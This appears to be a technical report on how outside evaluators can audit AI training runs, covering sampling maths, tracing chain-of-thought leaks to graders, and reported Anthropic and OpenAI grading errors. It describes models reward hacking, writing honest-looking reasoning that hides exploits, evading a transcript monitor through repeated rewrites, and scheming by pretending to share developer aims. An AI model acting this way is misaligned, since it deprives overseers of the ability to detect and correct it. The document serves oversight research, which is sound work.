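Let *p* be the share of items with a flaw, and *d* the probability that a reviewer who examines a flawed item recognises the flaw. Each randomly chosen item reveals a flaw with probability *pd*. If the draws are independent, the probability that *n* items reveal nothing is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. For a probability of at least 1 − β of finding a flaw, the evaluator needs:

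(1 − *pd*)ⁿ ≤ β, which gives *n* ≥ ln β / ln(1 − *pd*)

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − *pd*) is negative. With β = 0.05, for a 95% chance of finding a flaw, *n* is roughly 3 divided by *pd* when the flaw is rare. The exact results, rounded up, are:

| Share of items with the flaw | Sample if the reviewer recognises every flaw | Sample if the reviewer recognises half |
|---|---|---|
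| 8% | 36 | 74 |
| 3.8% | 78 | 157 |
| 1.5% | 199 | 398 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |
| 0.0015% | about 200,000 | about 400,000 |

According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, and the same fault affected two other models. An evaluator who read what the graders received in 36 random episodes would probably have found it. At OpenAI's figure of 1.5% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the evaluator would need to read 199 episodes. The bottom row is Redwood's hypothetical case in which a grader penalised 15 episodes in a million, and the sample needed would be too large for any team of human reviewers to read.

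The formula doesn't include population size. IAASA and the PCAOB both treat its effect on sample size as negligible unless the population is small. A sample of 36 episodes is as likely to reveal a flaw that affects 8% of episodes in a run of a billion as in a run of a million.

The chance that a reviewer recognises a flaw, *d*, is harder to determine. Auditors call the chance of error from causes other than sampling "non-sampling risk", and the PCAOB notes that an auditor may fail to recognise a misstatement even after examining every item. The formula also assumes that *d* is the same for every flawed item. If a reviewer doesn't realise that a summary of the reasoning counts as chain-of-thought text, *d* is zero for summaries, and a larger sample won't help the reviewer recognise them.

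Evaluators could estimate *d* by planting known flaws among test records and counting how many the reviewers find. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used a related method for tests of models. They built audit tasks with known answers and measured how performance changed with model access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's own model. They suggest extending the method to documentation and logs, which their experiments did not cover.

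Estimating how common something is takes a larger sample than finding one example of it. METR's researchers randomly sampled 30 agents' transcripts from the Hugging Face incident and found that 9 of the agents had received assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. The best estimate is therefore 30%, but because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 49%.

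### Choosing the sampling unit

The sampling unit is the item the evaluator selects, such as a run, an environment or an episode. The choice of unit can make a large difference when flaws are concentrated in a few places.

Take a hypothetical run with 200 environments, each of which produced the same number of episodes. Three environments have a faulty setting that sends the reasoning to the grader in every episode, so 1.5% of all episodes are flawed. If the evaluator samples environments and reads their code, the chance of missing all three after examining *n* of them is:

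(200 − *n*)(199 − *n*)(198 − *n*) / (200 × 199 × 198)

This falls below 5% at *n* = 126. The earlier formula would give 199 because it allows the evaluator to select the same environment more than once. An evaluator who has to examine 126 of the 200 environments might as well examine them all.

The evaluator could instead read 200 episodes drawn at random from the whole run, which would give a 95% chance of finding a flawed one. If the evaluator chooses ten environments at random and reads 20 episodes from each, the total is still 200, but the chance of finding the flaw drops to 14%, because it depends on whether the ten include one of the three faulty environments. Episodes from the same environment share its code, so reading more of them adds little.

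Sampling episodes works less well if the fault appears only occasionally. If the three environments exposed the reasoning in one episode out of ten, the evaluator would need 1,996 random episodes for a 95% chance of finding an exposure. Reading the code of 126 environments would still be enough if the reviewer recognised the fault. Sampling environments therefore works better for faults visible in code or settings, while sampling episodes works better for faults that appear only when the code runs.

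### Selecting the items

In simple random selection, every item has the same chance of selection, and the formulas above apply. Systematic selection takes items at regular intervals, such as every fiftieth episode after a random start. IAASA tells auditors to check that the interval does not coincide with a pattern in the population. If a run rotated through 50 environments in a fixed order, every fiftieth episode would come from the same environment.

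A developer might find it easier to hand over all the records from one day of training. This is called block selection. Under ISA 530 it is rarely suitable for drawing conclusions about a whole population, because neighbouring items tend to resemble each other. Haphazard selection, in which the auditor picks items without a system while trying to avoid bias, gives better coverage but no basis for calculating probabilities.

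Stratified selection divides the population into groups and samples each one separately. An evaluator might group episodes by training stage, grader version or the supplier of the environment. The results for each group apply only to that group, so the evaluator must combine them to draw conclusions about the whole run. ISA 530 also allows auditors to give larger items a greater chance of selection. An evaluator can do this for environments by selecting random episodes and reviewing the environment behind each one, since the environments used in the most episodes are the most likely to be selected.

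Stratifying by time can be useful. Redwood reports that an earlier fault in the training of Claude Opus 4.6 affected far fewer episodes than the 8% case, concentrated near the end. In a hypothetical run, a fault affects 40% of the episodes in the last 2% of the run and none before that. An evaluator sampling the whole run would need 373 episodes for a 95% chance of finding the fault, but one who suspected the final 2% would need only six from that period. Most of this reduction comes from suspecting the right period. An evaluator who divided the run into ten equal periods without suspecting any of them could need 36 episodes from each, or 360 in total, for the same chance of finding the fault.

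Under AS 2315, auditors individually examine any items for which they can't justify accepting sampling risk, and sample only from the rest. An evaluator using this kind of risk-based selection in a training review might examine every new grader, every emergency restart and every environment from a new contractor, then take a random sample of everything else. The random sample matters because the evaluator may be wrong about which items are risky. The evaluator should keep the two sets of results separate, because the high-risk items don't represent the whole population.

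When several confirmed exceptions share a feature, ISA 530 suggests finding every item with that feature and checking them all. For example, if two flawed episodes used the same grader version, the evaluator should check every run that used it. The standard allows auditors to dismiss an exception as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after further work shows that it doesn't represent the population.

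The evaluator should draw the sample, because even honest members of the developer's staff may prefer runs with tidy records. A sensible procedure is to fix the list first, keep a hash of it, and only then generate the random numbers that select the runs. The evaluator should then retrieve the records directly or receive them at short notice, leaving less time for anyone to alter them.

Some selected records may be unavailable because the developer deleted them or considers them too sensitive to share. Replacing them with other records could remove the episodes that matter from the sample. When auditors test a control, ISA 530 requires them to count an item as a deviation if they can apply neither the planned procedure nor a suitable alternative. Applying this rule to training records would give developers a reason to keep them, and would prevent developers from getting a clean result by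 withholding individual records.

### Scanning everything instead

AS 2315 says that an auditor who can't accept the uncertainty of a sample has to examine all the data, but that this is seldom justified. Software makes a full examination more practical for digital records, and the PCAOB has updated related standards to cover analysis done with software. But even a full examination would be misleading if the database were incomplete or altered.

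OpenAI discovered its accidental grading by building a system that automatically detects training on the chain of thought and running it on earlier training runs. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR asked for outside investigators to be able to run AI classifiers over training data, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training.

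A full scan can replace sampling when the developer has kept all the records and a program can recognise the flaw reliably. A program can reliably find exact copies of the reasoning in grader inputs, but not decide whether a fine-tuning dataset favours nicer-looking reasoning, because that requires judgement. Language models can help with such judgements, but they make mistakes. METR's researchers had to delegate much of their analysis of over a thousand very long transcripts to "often-unreliable AI agents".

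A reviewer can also combine scanning with sampling. Suppose a run has 10 million episodes, of which 150 are flawed. A classifier catches 90% of the flawed episodes and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It flags about 10,135 episodes, of which 135 are flawed. For a 95% chance of finding a flawed episode, the reviewer would need to read about 224 episodes chosen at random from those flagged, compared with about 200,000 chosen at random from the whole run. The reviewer should also read some unflagged episodes, in case the classifier misses a common type of flaw.

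### What a clean sample supports

If a reviewer who recognises every flaw finds none in a random sample of *n* items, the 95% upper limit on the flawed share is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 60 items, the limit is about 4.9%. In an example in AS 2315, an auditor may likewise accept that the true rate is probably below 5% after finding no deviations in 60 items, but not after finding two or more. If the reviewer recognises only half of the flaws, the limit for 60 items rises to about 9.7%.

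These limits allow for many flaws, since 4.9% of a run of 10 million episodes is about 490,000 episodes. An evaluator could write, "We found no chain-of-thought text in the grader inputs for 60 randomly selected episodes, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 4.9%." This result would not support a claim that no grader had received such text.

A clean sample is much stronger evidence against common exposure than against rare exposure. If graders had read the reasoning in 8% of episodes, a sample of 60 would be clean only 0.7% of the time, so a clean result multiplies the odds of no exposure, compared with 8% exposure, by about 149. Under Redwood's scenario of 15 affected episodes in a million, the sample would be clean 99.9% of the time, so a clean result would barely change the odds.

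The calculation is even less useful if someone is deliberately hiding a run. They could leave it off the list, so that random sampling can't select it, or make its records look ordinary, so that a reviewer would almost certainly miss the flaw. In either case, increasing the sample from 60 to 60,000 would barely improve the evaluator's chance of detecting the concealment.

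## Reviewing training code and run configurations

Training code governs every episode that passes through it, including those the developer has since deleted, while a sampled episode shows only what happened once. An evaluator with a reliable list of runs can therefore review the code and settings used for them. The claim "we did not grade the chain of thought" is a useful example because Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to report accidental exceptions to it.

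### Establishing what ran

The code in a developer's repository today may differ from the code that trained a model eight months ago. The evaluator starts with the cluster's job record, which should identify the commit and the container image, a packaged copy of the software that ran on the machines. The commit may not match the code that ran, because an engineer can launch a run from a working copy with changes that were never committed. To check, the evaluator can rebuild the software from the commit and compare it with the stored image, or read the files inside the image.

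Settings usually come in layers. The code supplies defaults, one file overrides them for a family of models, another overrides them for a particular environment, and the engineer may type further changes at launch. The values that remain after these overrides are the resolved configuration. Suppose that graders don't see reasoning by default, but a file for office tasks turns access on because someone once needed it for debugging. An evaluator who read only the defaults would wrongly confirm a claim that graders don't see reasoning. The safest course is to read the resolved configuration that the program saved at launch and also recompute it from the layers.

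Some settings aren't in the repository. A grader's prompt may be stored in a database, and a preference model (a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer) may run as a separate service that its own team updates. The evaluator needs to know which version of each was in use during the run and, if the run was restarted, needs to check each segment separately.

### Finding everything that can affect learning

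The reward for an episode is often a sum. For a task *x*, a chain of thought *c* and an answer *y*, the code might compute:

*R*(*x*, *c*, *y*) = *r*_tests(*x*, *y*) + α · *r*_pref(*x*, *y*) − β · length(*c*)

The first term comes from hidden tests and the second from a preference model. The weights α and β are set in the configuration. No grader reads the reasoning here, but if β is above zero, longer reasoning lowers the reward. The evaluator should write out this sum for each environment, note what each term takes as input, and look up the weights in the resolved configuration.

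Code can also act on an episode after scoring it. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, use a common type of algorithm in which the model makes *G* attempts at the same task. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − (*R*₁ + … + *R*_G) / *G*

The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights in the direction Σ *A*ᵢ ∇log π(*c*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ | *x*), where π is the probability the model gives to the whole attempt, including its reasoning. Code that discards attempts with alarming reasoning before this step changes what the model learns without changing any reward. Code that repeats some attempts or counts them more heavily also changes what the model learns.

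Many runs include a KL penalty, which discourages the model's token probabilities from moving away from those of an earlier copy of the model. If the penalty covers the reasoning tokens, it puts pressure on the reasoning even if no grader scores it. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, trained models in a coding environment with known flaws, and the models learned to exploit the flaws despite being told not to. The model's reasoning matched its actions in the run without a KL penalty but not in the run with one. Two runs are weak evidence, but the setting may be a single line in a configuration, and a search for graders would miss it.

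A similar search for supervised fine-tuning should include the code that selects training examples. Anthropic reports that some of the fine-tuning data for Claude Mythos Preview came from earlier models' transcripts and passed through filters that could read the chain of thought. No reward was involved, but a filter that rejects certain reasoning still determines which reasoning the model learns to imitate.

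Sometimes developers grade the chain of thought deliberately. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses one language model to judge each attempt in two separate calls. One call receives the answer without the reasoning and checks whether the answer matches a target outcome. The other receives the reasoning without the answer and checks whether the reasoning openly cites the influence that the experimenters planted in the prompt and commits to the target outcome. An attempt earns +4 if both judgments are positive, −2 if only one is, and 0 if neither is. An evaluator who listed graders by name would find one model and might check only the call that doesn't receive the reasoning. The grading is meant to make the reasoning more candid, but the claim "we did not grade the chain of thought" would still be false.

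### Following the reasoning text to the grader

The evaluator can trace the text forwards from the point where the model writes its reasoning, and backwards from each grader, filter and penalty. If the claim is true, the two traces never meet. This hypothetical pseudocode shows how small a fault can be:

```
# Correct: the grader receives the task and the answer only
def score(episode):
    answer = render(episode.messages, keep_reasoning=False)
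    return grader(task=episode.task, response=answer)

# Faulty: render() keeps the reasoning unless told not to
def score(episode):
    answer = render(episode.messages)
    return grader(task=episode.task, response=answer)
```

The faulty version never mentions reasoning, so a search for that word would find the correct function and miss the faulty one. The variable's name, "answer", also wrongly suggests that it holds only the answer. The evaluator has to open `render()` and read its default to see the fault. If forty environments call `render()`, the evaluator has to check all forty calls, and changing the default to `False` would correct every call that relies on it.

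Reasoning can also reach a grader indirectly. A model may copy its reasoning into a file that the grader later opens. Another model may summarise the transcript for the grader and include the reasoning. The software that separates reasoning from answers may fail when an attempt reaches its length limit mid-reasoning, and pass on the whole text as the answer. This fault would affect only unusually long attempts, so a reviewer who tested only short ones would miss it.

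Taint-tracking programs can do part of this work by labeling a piece of data at its source and reporting every function it reaches. They can't follow the data when the code sends text to a separate service or chooses a function by name while running, so the evaluator needs to trace those connections by hand.

### Running a marked episode

After reading the code, the evaluator can insert a marker into the reasoning of a test episode and run the episode through each scoring path, using the original run's resolved configuration. An invented name with an odd fact attached is a better marker than a random string, because a summary is more likely to keep it. The evaluator then searches for the marker in everything the graders received and checks whether the filters removed the episode.

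Redwood Research also suggests altering the chain of thought in large numbers of sampled episodes to see whether the scores change. The replacements should vary in length and content. A replacement of the same length as the original can't reveal a length penalty, and a bland one may not change the score if the grader responds only to admissions of cheating. Useful replacements would include one that is much shorter, one that confidently praises the answer and one in which the model admits to breaking a rule.

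If the scoring code is deterministic, one changed score proves that the reward depends on the reasoning. With a language-model grader, the evaluator has to compare average scores. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs about 16σ²/δ² gradings, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. If the standard deviation is one point on a ten-point scale, detecting an average shift of a tenth of a point takes about 1,600 gradings of each version, while finding the marker in the grader's input takes only one grading.

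### What happened at Anthropic

In its April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said that it does not train against chains of thought, with two exceptions: the filtering of fine-tuning data, and a technical error that gave reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes came from training on graphical computer use, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering environments. In some cases the reward code included preference models.

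The error also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it persisted across at least three models. Anthropic's account doesn't describe the faulty code, when the fault began or how staff found it. The company redacted some text there to protect its intellectual property. Before training, it had checked its environments for reward hacks (ways to earn a reward without doing the task) and for mismatches between prompts and rewards. These checks found numerous problems, but an environment could presumably pass them while sending the model's reasoning to the reward code.

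Anthropic doesn't know whether the error significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considers it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets. In one of Anthropic's tests, replacing the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase didn't hurt its performance, which suggests that it wasn't hiding useful information in the wording. In another, SHADE-Arena, a model tries to complete a secret side task unnoticed. The success rate on transcripts with long chains of thought rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Neither result isolates the effect of the error, because Mythos Preview is more capable in general than its predecessors, and its immediate predecessor, Opus 4.6, had the same fault in its training.

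Anthropic also disclosed that, early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. An evaluator who read only the code for Mythos Preview would see an ordinary dataset of transcripts.

Anthropic's passages on the error do not describe a specific fix. The update says more generally that the company's mistakes in training, monitoring, evaluation and security reflect "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

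Redwood Research criticised Anthropic mainly for repeating the mistake. An earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, and Redwood argued that Anthropic should have reworked its process when it found that error. Claude Opus 4's reasoning had also been exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid this. Redwood credits METR and Anthropic with clearing up that point. Redwood guessed that many teams build environments in parallel, that each can make the same mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all. It estimated that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and setting up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments a couple of person-weeks.

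These are guesses by outsiders, and Redwood calls its account of the cause wild speculation. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's risk report relied little on readable reasoning, and doesn't treat the incidents as typical of the company's safety work. In the same post, Redwood applauded OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping its models' reasoning out of training, but OpenAI disclosed its own error in May.

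### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI's Micah Carroll and four colleagues published the disclosure, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, in May 2026. According to Redwood Research, language models that scored transcripts had access to the chain of thought during part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, including 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood's review doesn't identify the faulty code or how long the fault lasted. OpenAI found the problem by building a detector for this kind of training and applying it to past runs. Redwood thinks it's plausible that the detector will reliably prevent a recurrence at OpenAI.

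OpenAI then measured how much the reasoning had affected the scores. It compared a grader that saw the reasoning with one that did not, and two versions of the second grader with slightly different prompts. The graders in each pair agreed about equally often. Redwood pointed out that if a small prompt change alters 3% of the scores, this comparison can't rule out that access to the reasoning alters 1%. Redwood would have preferred to see the average change in reward due to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of rewards during training.

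A small effect can matter when the training run is very large. Redwood supposed that a run involved ten trillion tokens, that 1.5% of them went through the affected grader, and that access to the reasoning changed 1% of those scores. That would be 10¹³ × 0.015 × 0.01 = 1.5 billion tokens of training that put pressure on the chain of thought. Redwood said this amount could plausibly exceed the total training in almost all published research on how quickly such pressure makes reasoning uninformative.

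OpenAI partly addressed this by deliberately applying such pressure in several experiments, and found that various properties of the reasoning did not change. In all but one experiment, the pressure affected more samples than it had in any released model. Redwood found this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI had studied, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. It was less sure about rare statements, such as a model's mention of a goal it should not have, which might disappear much faster.

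Redwood saw an early draft of the post and discussed it in detail with OpenAI staff, who revised it to address Redwood's most important criticisms and questions. The post still omitted the total amount of reinforcement learning, and OpenAI staff could not share their reasons for thinking Redwood's power-seeking scenario unlikely. Redwood's review does not mention access to the training code, the graders' inputs or the detector. It is best read as an informed opinion on OpenAI's argument, since Redwood had no way to confirm the underlying facts.

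On that basis, Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and had no major objection to its monitorability score. Redwood added that even in the bad scenario, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage, because the model would have learned only to stop mentioning its goals. The main harm would be losing evidence that the model had such goals at all.

### Which check would have found each error

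| Error | A check likely to find it | A check likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: reward code could see the reasoning in about 8% of episodes | Reading 100 random reward inputs, or running a marked episode in each environment | Searching environments for reward hacks |
| Anthropic: the earlier Opus 4.6 error, under 0.01% of samples | Tracing the code of every environment, especially those in use near the end of the run | Reading 100 random reward inputs |
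| Anthropic: unclear priorities for Opus 4 | Asking staff what the rule was and who knew it | A search only for breaches of a written rule |
| Anthropic: filters on fine-tuning data | Reading the code that selects training examples | A review of reinforcement learning graders |
| OpenAI: graders read the reasoning in 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking | Searching grader inputs for reasoning text | Changing the reasoning and comparing a few hundred scores |

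Redwood proposed the check of 100 random inputs. At an exposure rate of 0.01%, such a sample would include an affected episode only about one time in a hundred. Redwood added that whoever reads the inputs must know to look for exposed reasoning, since miscommunication may have been part of the problem. It also noted that a developer may have no representative sample of its environments until it has trained a model on them. Before that first run, reviewers have to rely mainly on code tracing and marked episodes.

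At OpenAI, an outside evaluator who made only a modest comparison of scores might have concluded that the graders never saw the reasoning.

### Large codebases and models as reviewers

No evaluator can read all of a frontier developer's code in a few weeks, but checking this claim requires only the code that runs between the end of an episode and the change in the weights. The amount of work depends mostly on how that code is designed. If every environment sends its episodes through one shared function that removes the reasoning, the evaluator can study that function closely and then check that nothing bypasses it. If each team builds its own grader inputs, the evaluator has to check every environment separately.

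A developer can make the claim much easier to check by running the reward code as a separate process that never receives the reasoning. The evaluator then needs to inspect only the data sent to that process, and a careless default inside an environment can no longer expose the reasoning to the reward code. This separation can make debugging harder, because engineers sometimes have good reasons to look at reasoning and scores together, but they could do that in a copy of the environment that has no connection to training.

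AI systems now write much of this code. Anthropic says its staff use Mythos Preview heavily for coding, including for work on model training. An evaluator who asks the engineer why a grader call has a certain setting may therefore learn that the engineer never noticed it. Redwood expects errors of this kind to become more common as developers delegate more work, because current AI systems mainly try to do well on what someone might check. It also says a future system might introduce such errors on purpose.

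Developers also already use models to review code. OpenAI lists code review by AI agents among its layers of defence, and Anthropic includes AI-assisted review of proposed code changes among its measures for blocking harmful actions. Models are useful for tracing because they can inspect every grader call in every environment, which a person would find tedious. The evaluator should ask the model for the exact path from the reasoning to the grader, which a person can then confirm by running a marked episode. A model's statement that a file is clean is weak evidence until the evaluator has measured how often the model misses planted faults.

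Anthropic has published test results for a monitor that reads training transcripts rather than code. A key component of the monitor detected about 90% of a set of realistic reward hacks often enough to count as a severe issue. It missed one because the prompt said the hack was allowed. A model that reviews code might likewise accept a comment saying that a grader is allowed to read the reasoning.

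Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of hacks that the monitor had caught. With one attempt, it never pushed a hack below the threshold for a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and a view of the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it succeeded for about 40% of the hacks. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard because it doesn't train models against the monitor. But repeated attempts are normal in software development, where an AI agent revises its code in response to the reviewer's objections and resubmits it until the reviewer approves. If the author and the reviewer are both models, the evaluator should look at the rejected versions as well as the accepted one.

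### What clean code leaves open

Even if a review establishes that no grader, filter or penalty used the chain of thought, the reasoning may still be uninformative, because rewarding an answer also reinforces the reasoning before it. Redwood calls this "spillover" and thinks that it, or training on earlier models' outputs, may well have affected OpenAI's models more than the small amount of accidental grading did. Yan and Hewitt trace the concern to *Output supervision can obfuscate the chain of thought* (2025) by Jacob Drori and colleagues, and experiments in 2026 measured the problem under different conditions.

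Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, trained small open models in three environments with exploitable scoring. The mathematics environment accepted any negative number as correct, the coding environment rewarded programs that passed two visible tests, and the formalisation environment asked for formal versions of mathematical statements but checked only whether they compiled. A monitor read the models' reasoning and judged whether they were exploiting the flaw. Its accuracy fell sharply in the mathematics and formalisation environments, even when the reward depended on the output alone, because the models wrote what looked like honest working and then gave an answer that exploited the flaw. When the researchers also rewarded the models for satisfying the monitor, its accuracy fell further in those two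 environments and fell in the coding environment too.

The reasoning stayed easy to read throughout. After training on the output reward alone, it scored at least 3.97 out of 4 for legibility. Its scores for coverage, which is how completely the reasoning accounts for the answer, were only 0.81 in the coding environment, 2.13 in mathematics and 0.98 in formalisation. An evaluator who read a few fluent transcripts could easily trust them too much.

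Yan and Hewitt compared pairs of models that differed only in their reward, which matched the instructions for one model and contradicted them for the other. Every reward depended only on the task and the output, so all of them would pass a review that checks whether rewards have access to the chain of thought. The monitor's score below is the share of episodes from the wrongly rewarded model that it flagged, multiplied by the share from the correctly rewarded model that it did not flag. A perfect monitor scores 1, and one that flags episodes at random with 50% probability scores 0.25.

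| Task | What the wrong reward favoured | Outputs that followed the wrong reward | Monitor's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer within a word limit | Exceeding the limit | 100% | 0.30 to 0.34 |
| Compare two equally good responses | Preferring the one from Google's Gemini | 93% to 100% | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Write a correct program | Passing some tests but not all | 59% to 67% | 0.01 to 0.26 |

The ranges cover three base models. On average, the monitor flagged only 18% of the episodes in which a model followed the wrong reward. In the word-limit task, models reasoned about staying within the limit and then wrote up to three times that many words. A stronger monitor raised the average score by only 0.12. It did not improve the score on the comparison task, because the reasoning there rarely mentioned the bias.

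These experiments exaggerate the problem in some respects. Yan and Hewitt's rewards were deliberately wrong, and Anwar and colleagues nudged their models towards the exploits with hints or examples. A production environment is more likely to have a few weak tests than a reward that punishes correct programs. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make reasoning easier to monitor, though the gain depends strongly on which problems the model trains on.

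A code review can still reduce this risk if it checks whether each reward matches the prompt's instructions. An evaluator who saw that a grader gave full marks only to programs that failed a test would report it, regardless of what the grader could read. Removing an open contradiction between the reward and the prompt doesn't always help, though. When Yan and Hewitt took the word limit out of the prompt, so that the reward no longer contradicted anything the model had read, the monitor's score fell for two of the three models and rose for the third.

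Some of the proposed remedies would themselves fail a strict review. Anwar and colleagues start from a bound on how useful a monitor can be. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the reasoning and *Y* the property that the monitor tries to predict. The most accuracy that an ideal monitor can gain from reading the reasoning, δ, satisfies:

0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*))

Here *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*) is the information that the reasoning carries about the property beyond what the prompt reveals. If it is zero, no monitor can gain anything from the reasoning, whatever the graders saw. The experimenters therefore added a reward for reasoning that makes the model's output more predictable. Coverage rose to 2.60, 3.33 and 2.47 in the three environments, and monitors stayed more accurate. But the new reward depends on the reasoning, so a developer that used it could not truthfully say that none of its rewards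 did.

Yan and Hewitt found a remedy that keeps the reward on the output. They had a language model infer from past episodes what the reward really favoured. They put this description into the prompt for half of the attempts in a second training run, then trained the model to produce the same reasoning without it. The monitor caught 85% of misbehaving episodes, up from 18%, but it also raised more false alarms about correctly trained models. This run and the original would look the same in a review of grader inputs.

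## Reading experiment logs, training transcripts and checkpoints

An evaluator can use code and settings to work out what a training run was supposed to do. The experiment log records what happened, so it is the main evidence for claims about events during training, such as "we saw no sign of reward hacking" or "we fixed the fault and changed nothing else".

### What the log contains

| Part of the log | What an evaluator can learn from it | What it may leave out |
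|---|---|---|
| Metrics, usually averages for each step | When the model's behaviour or scores changed | Rare events, which barely move an average |
| Reward by component | Which terms made up the reward and how much each contributed | Terms that the code adds after logging |
| Stored episodes | What the model wrote and what score it received | Episodes that the software didn't save |
| Alerts | What the automatic monitors flagged, and when | Problems that no monitor was looking for |
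| Restarts | Where the run stopped and which checkpoint it resumed from | Why staff restarted it |
| Manual interventions | Who changed a setting, dataset or grader during the run | Changes that staff made outside the logging system |
| Checkpoints | How the model behaves at that point in training | Behaviour that came and went between two saves |

Stored episodes are the most informative of these records, but their value depends on what the developer saved with them. A transcript that includes the model's reasoning doesn't show whether the grader saw that reasoning, so the evaluator also needs the input the grader received.

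An absence of alerts is also ambiguous, because a monitor that raised none for three days may have found no problems or may have been switched off. A daily count of the episodes it scanned would show which. When there are alerts, the evaluator should check who closed each one and why.

### Testing a claim against the log

The evaluator should work out what the log ought to look like if the claim is true before opening it, because it is easy to explain away an odd pattern after seeing it. Take a hypothetical developer who says that the reward in a run came only from hidden tests and a preference model. For each episode *i*, the evaluator can subtract those two components from the recorded total:

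*e*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − *r*_tests,ᵢ − α · *r*_pref,ᵢ

If the claim is true, the remainder *e*ᵢ should be zero in every episode, apart from rounding error. A program can check this for all stored episodes.

Suppose the remainder is zero until step 12,400 and averages −0.03 afterwards. There may be a harmless explanation, such as a cap on rewards or a change in how the software logs one component. The evaluator can narrow down the cause by checking what the remainder varies with. In this example, it is −0.02 for episodes with 2,000 tokens of reasoning and −0.05 for episodes with 5,000, which is what a penalty of 0.00001 per token would produce. The total reward would be a poor guide because harder tasks tend to produce both longer reasoning and more failures, so the total could fall as reasoning gets longer even without a penalty.

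The evaluator then looks for the change responsible. The log shows a restart at step 12,400, so the evaluator compares the resolved configurations from before and after the restart, finds the new setting, and looks for the message or ticket that explains it. If the engineer made the change to save computing time, the developer's claim is still false, but the engineer was probably not trying to influence the content of the reasoning.

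A log can also match the predictions even when the claim is misleading. If the developer's code discarded episodes with alarming reasoning after scoring them, every remainder would still be zero. The evaluator should therefore also predict the episode counts. The numbers of episodes generated, scored and used to update the weights should match unless the developer can explain the difference.

### Comparing checkpoints from before and after a change

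Once the evaluator has found a change, checkpoints can help show whether it affected the model. In the example, the evaluator could give the same tasks to the checkpoints from steps 12,000 and 13,000 and compare the length and content of their reasoning. The evaluator should also compare steps 11,000 and 12,000, since models change throughout training. If reasoning became 1% shorter over the earlier interval and 15% shorter over the later one, the penalty is a plausible cause.

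If the restart also introduced new environments, they are another plausible cause besides the penalty. The best test would be to resume training from step 12,000, changing only the penalty, though that takes compute and the developer's cooperation.

Comparing how often two checkpoints show a rare behaviour takes many attempts. Suppose a model mentions its grader in 2% of attempts before a change and 1% after it. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about 2,300 independent attempts from each checkpoint. The developer must also have kept suitable checkpoints. If it saved one every 1,000 steps, a habit that lasted 400 steps could appear and disappear between two of them.

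Developers make related comparisons in their own research. For example, OpenAI studied how the monitorability of reasoning changes with reinforcement learning and pretraining scale.

### Apollo Research's training-run assessments

In July 2026, Apollo Research proposed third-party training-run assessments, which would make this kind of work routine. Each assessment would analyze post-training (the stages after pretraining) in depth in the lead-up to a model's release, through checkpoint evaluations, data inspections and process reviews.

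In a checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator tests intermediate checkpoints without seeing training data. The developer can run a fixed set of the evaluator's tests and return the transcripts, or it can let the evaluator query the checkpoints directly. Apollo prefers direct queries because the evaluator can follow up on surprising answers. Direct queries also provide better evidence, since an evaluator who receives transcripts has to trust that the developer tested the right checkpoint.

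A data inspection covers fine-tuning datasets, environments, reward models and stored episodes. Unlike checkpoint tests, it can show whether a model misbehaved on the tasks it was trained on and received a reward for doing so. Apollo suggests starting with two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, for instance because the later one mentions its graders much more often. The developer would share only the training data used between them. It could also share data from an old run, whose secrets are less valuable, or run the evaluator's grading prompts on its own data and report the scores. Reporting only the scores exposes the least, but Apollo expects evaluators would need to see some raw data to write good prompts.

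In a process review, the developer documents what it noticed during training and how it responded. Apollo thinks this would reveal fewer trade secrets than a data inspection. It is also the part of an audit most likely to uncover that a developer repeatedly cleaned up alarming reasoning, which may leave no trace in any grader.

### Would tests of the final checkpoint miss scheming?

Apollo Research argues for examining earlier checkpoints because of how a model might learn to scheme. A scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses well when to scheme and evaluators can't understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. Apollo expects that neither would be true at first. In the story it finds most plausible, a model with a misaligned goal discovers during reinforcement learning that it earns more reward by behaving as its developer wants, so it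 pretends to share the developer's aims. Because this strategy is new and difficult, the model has to work through it in writing.

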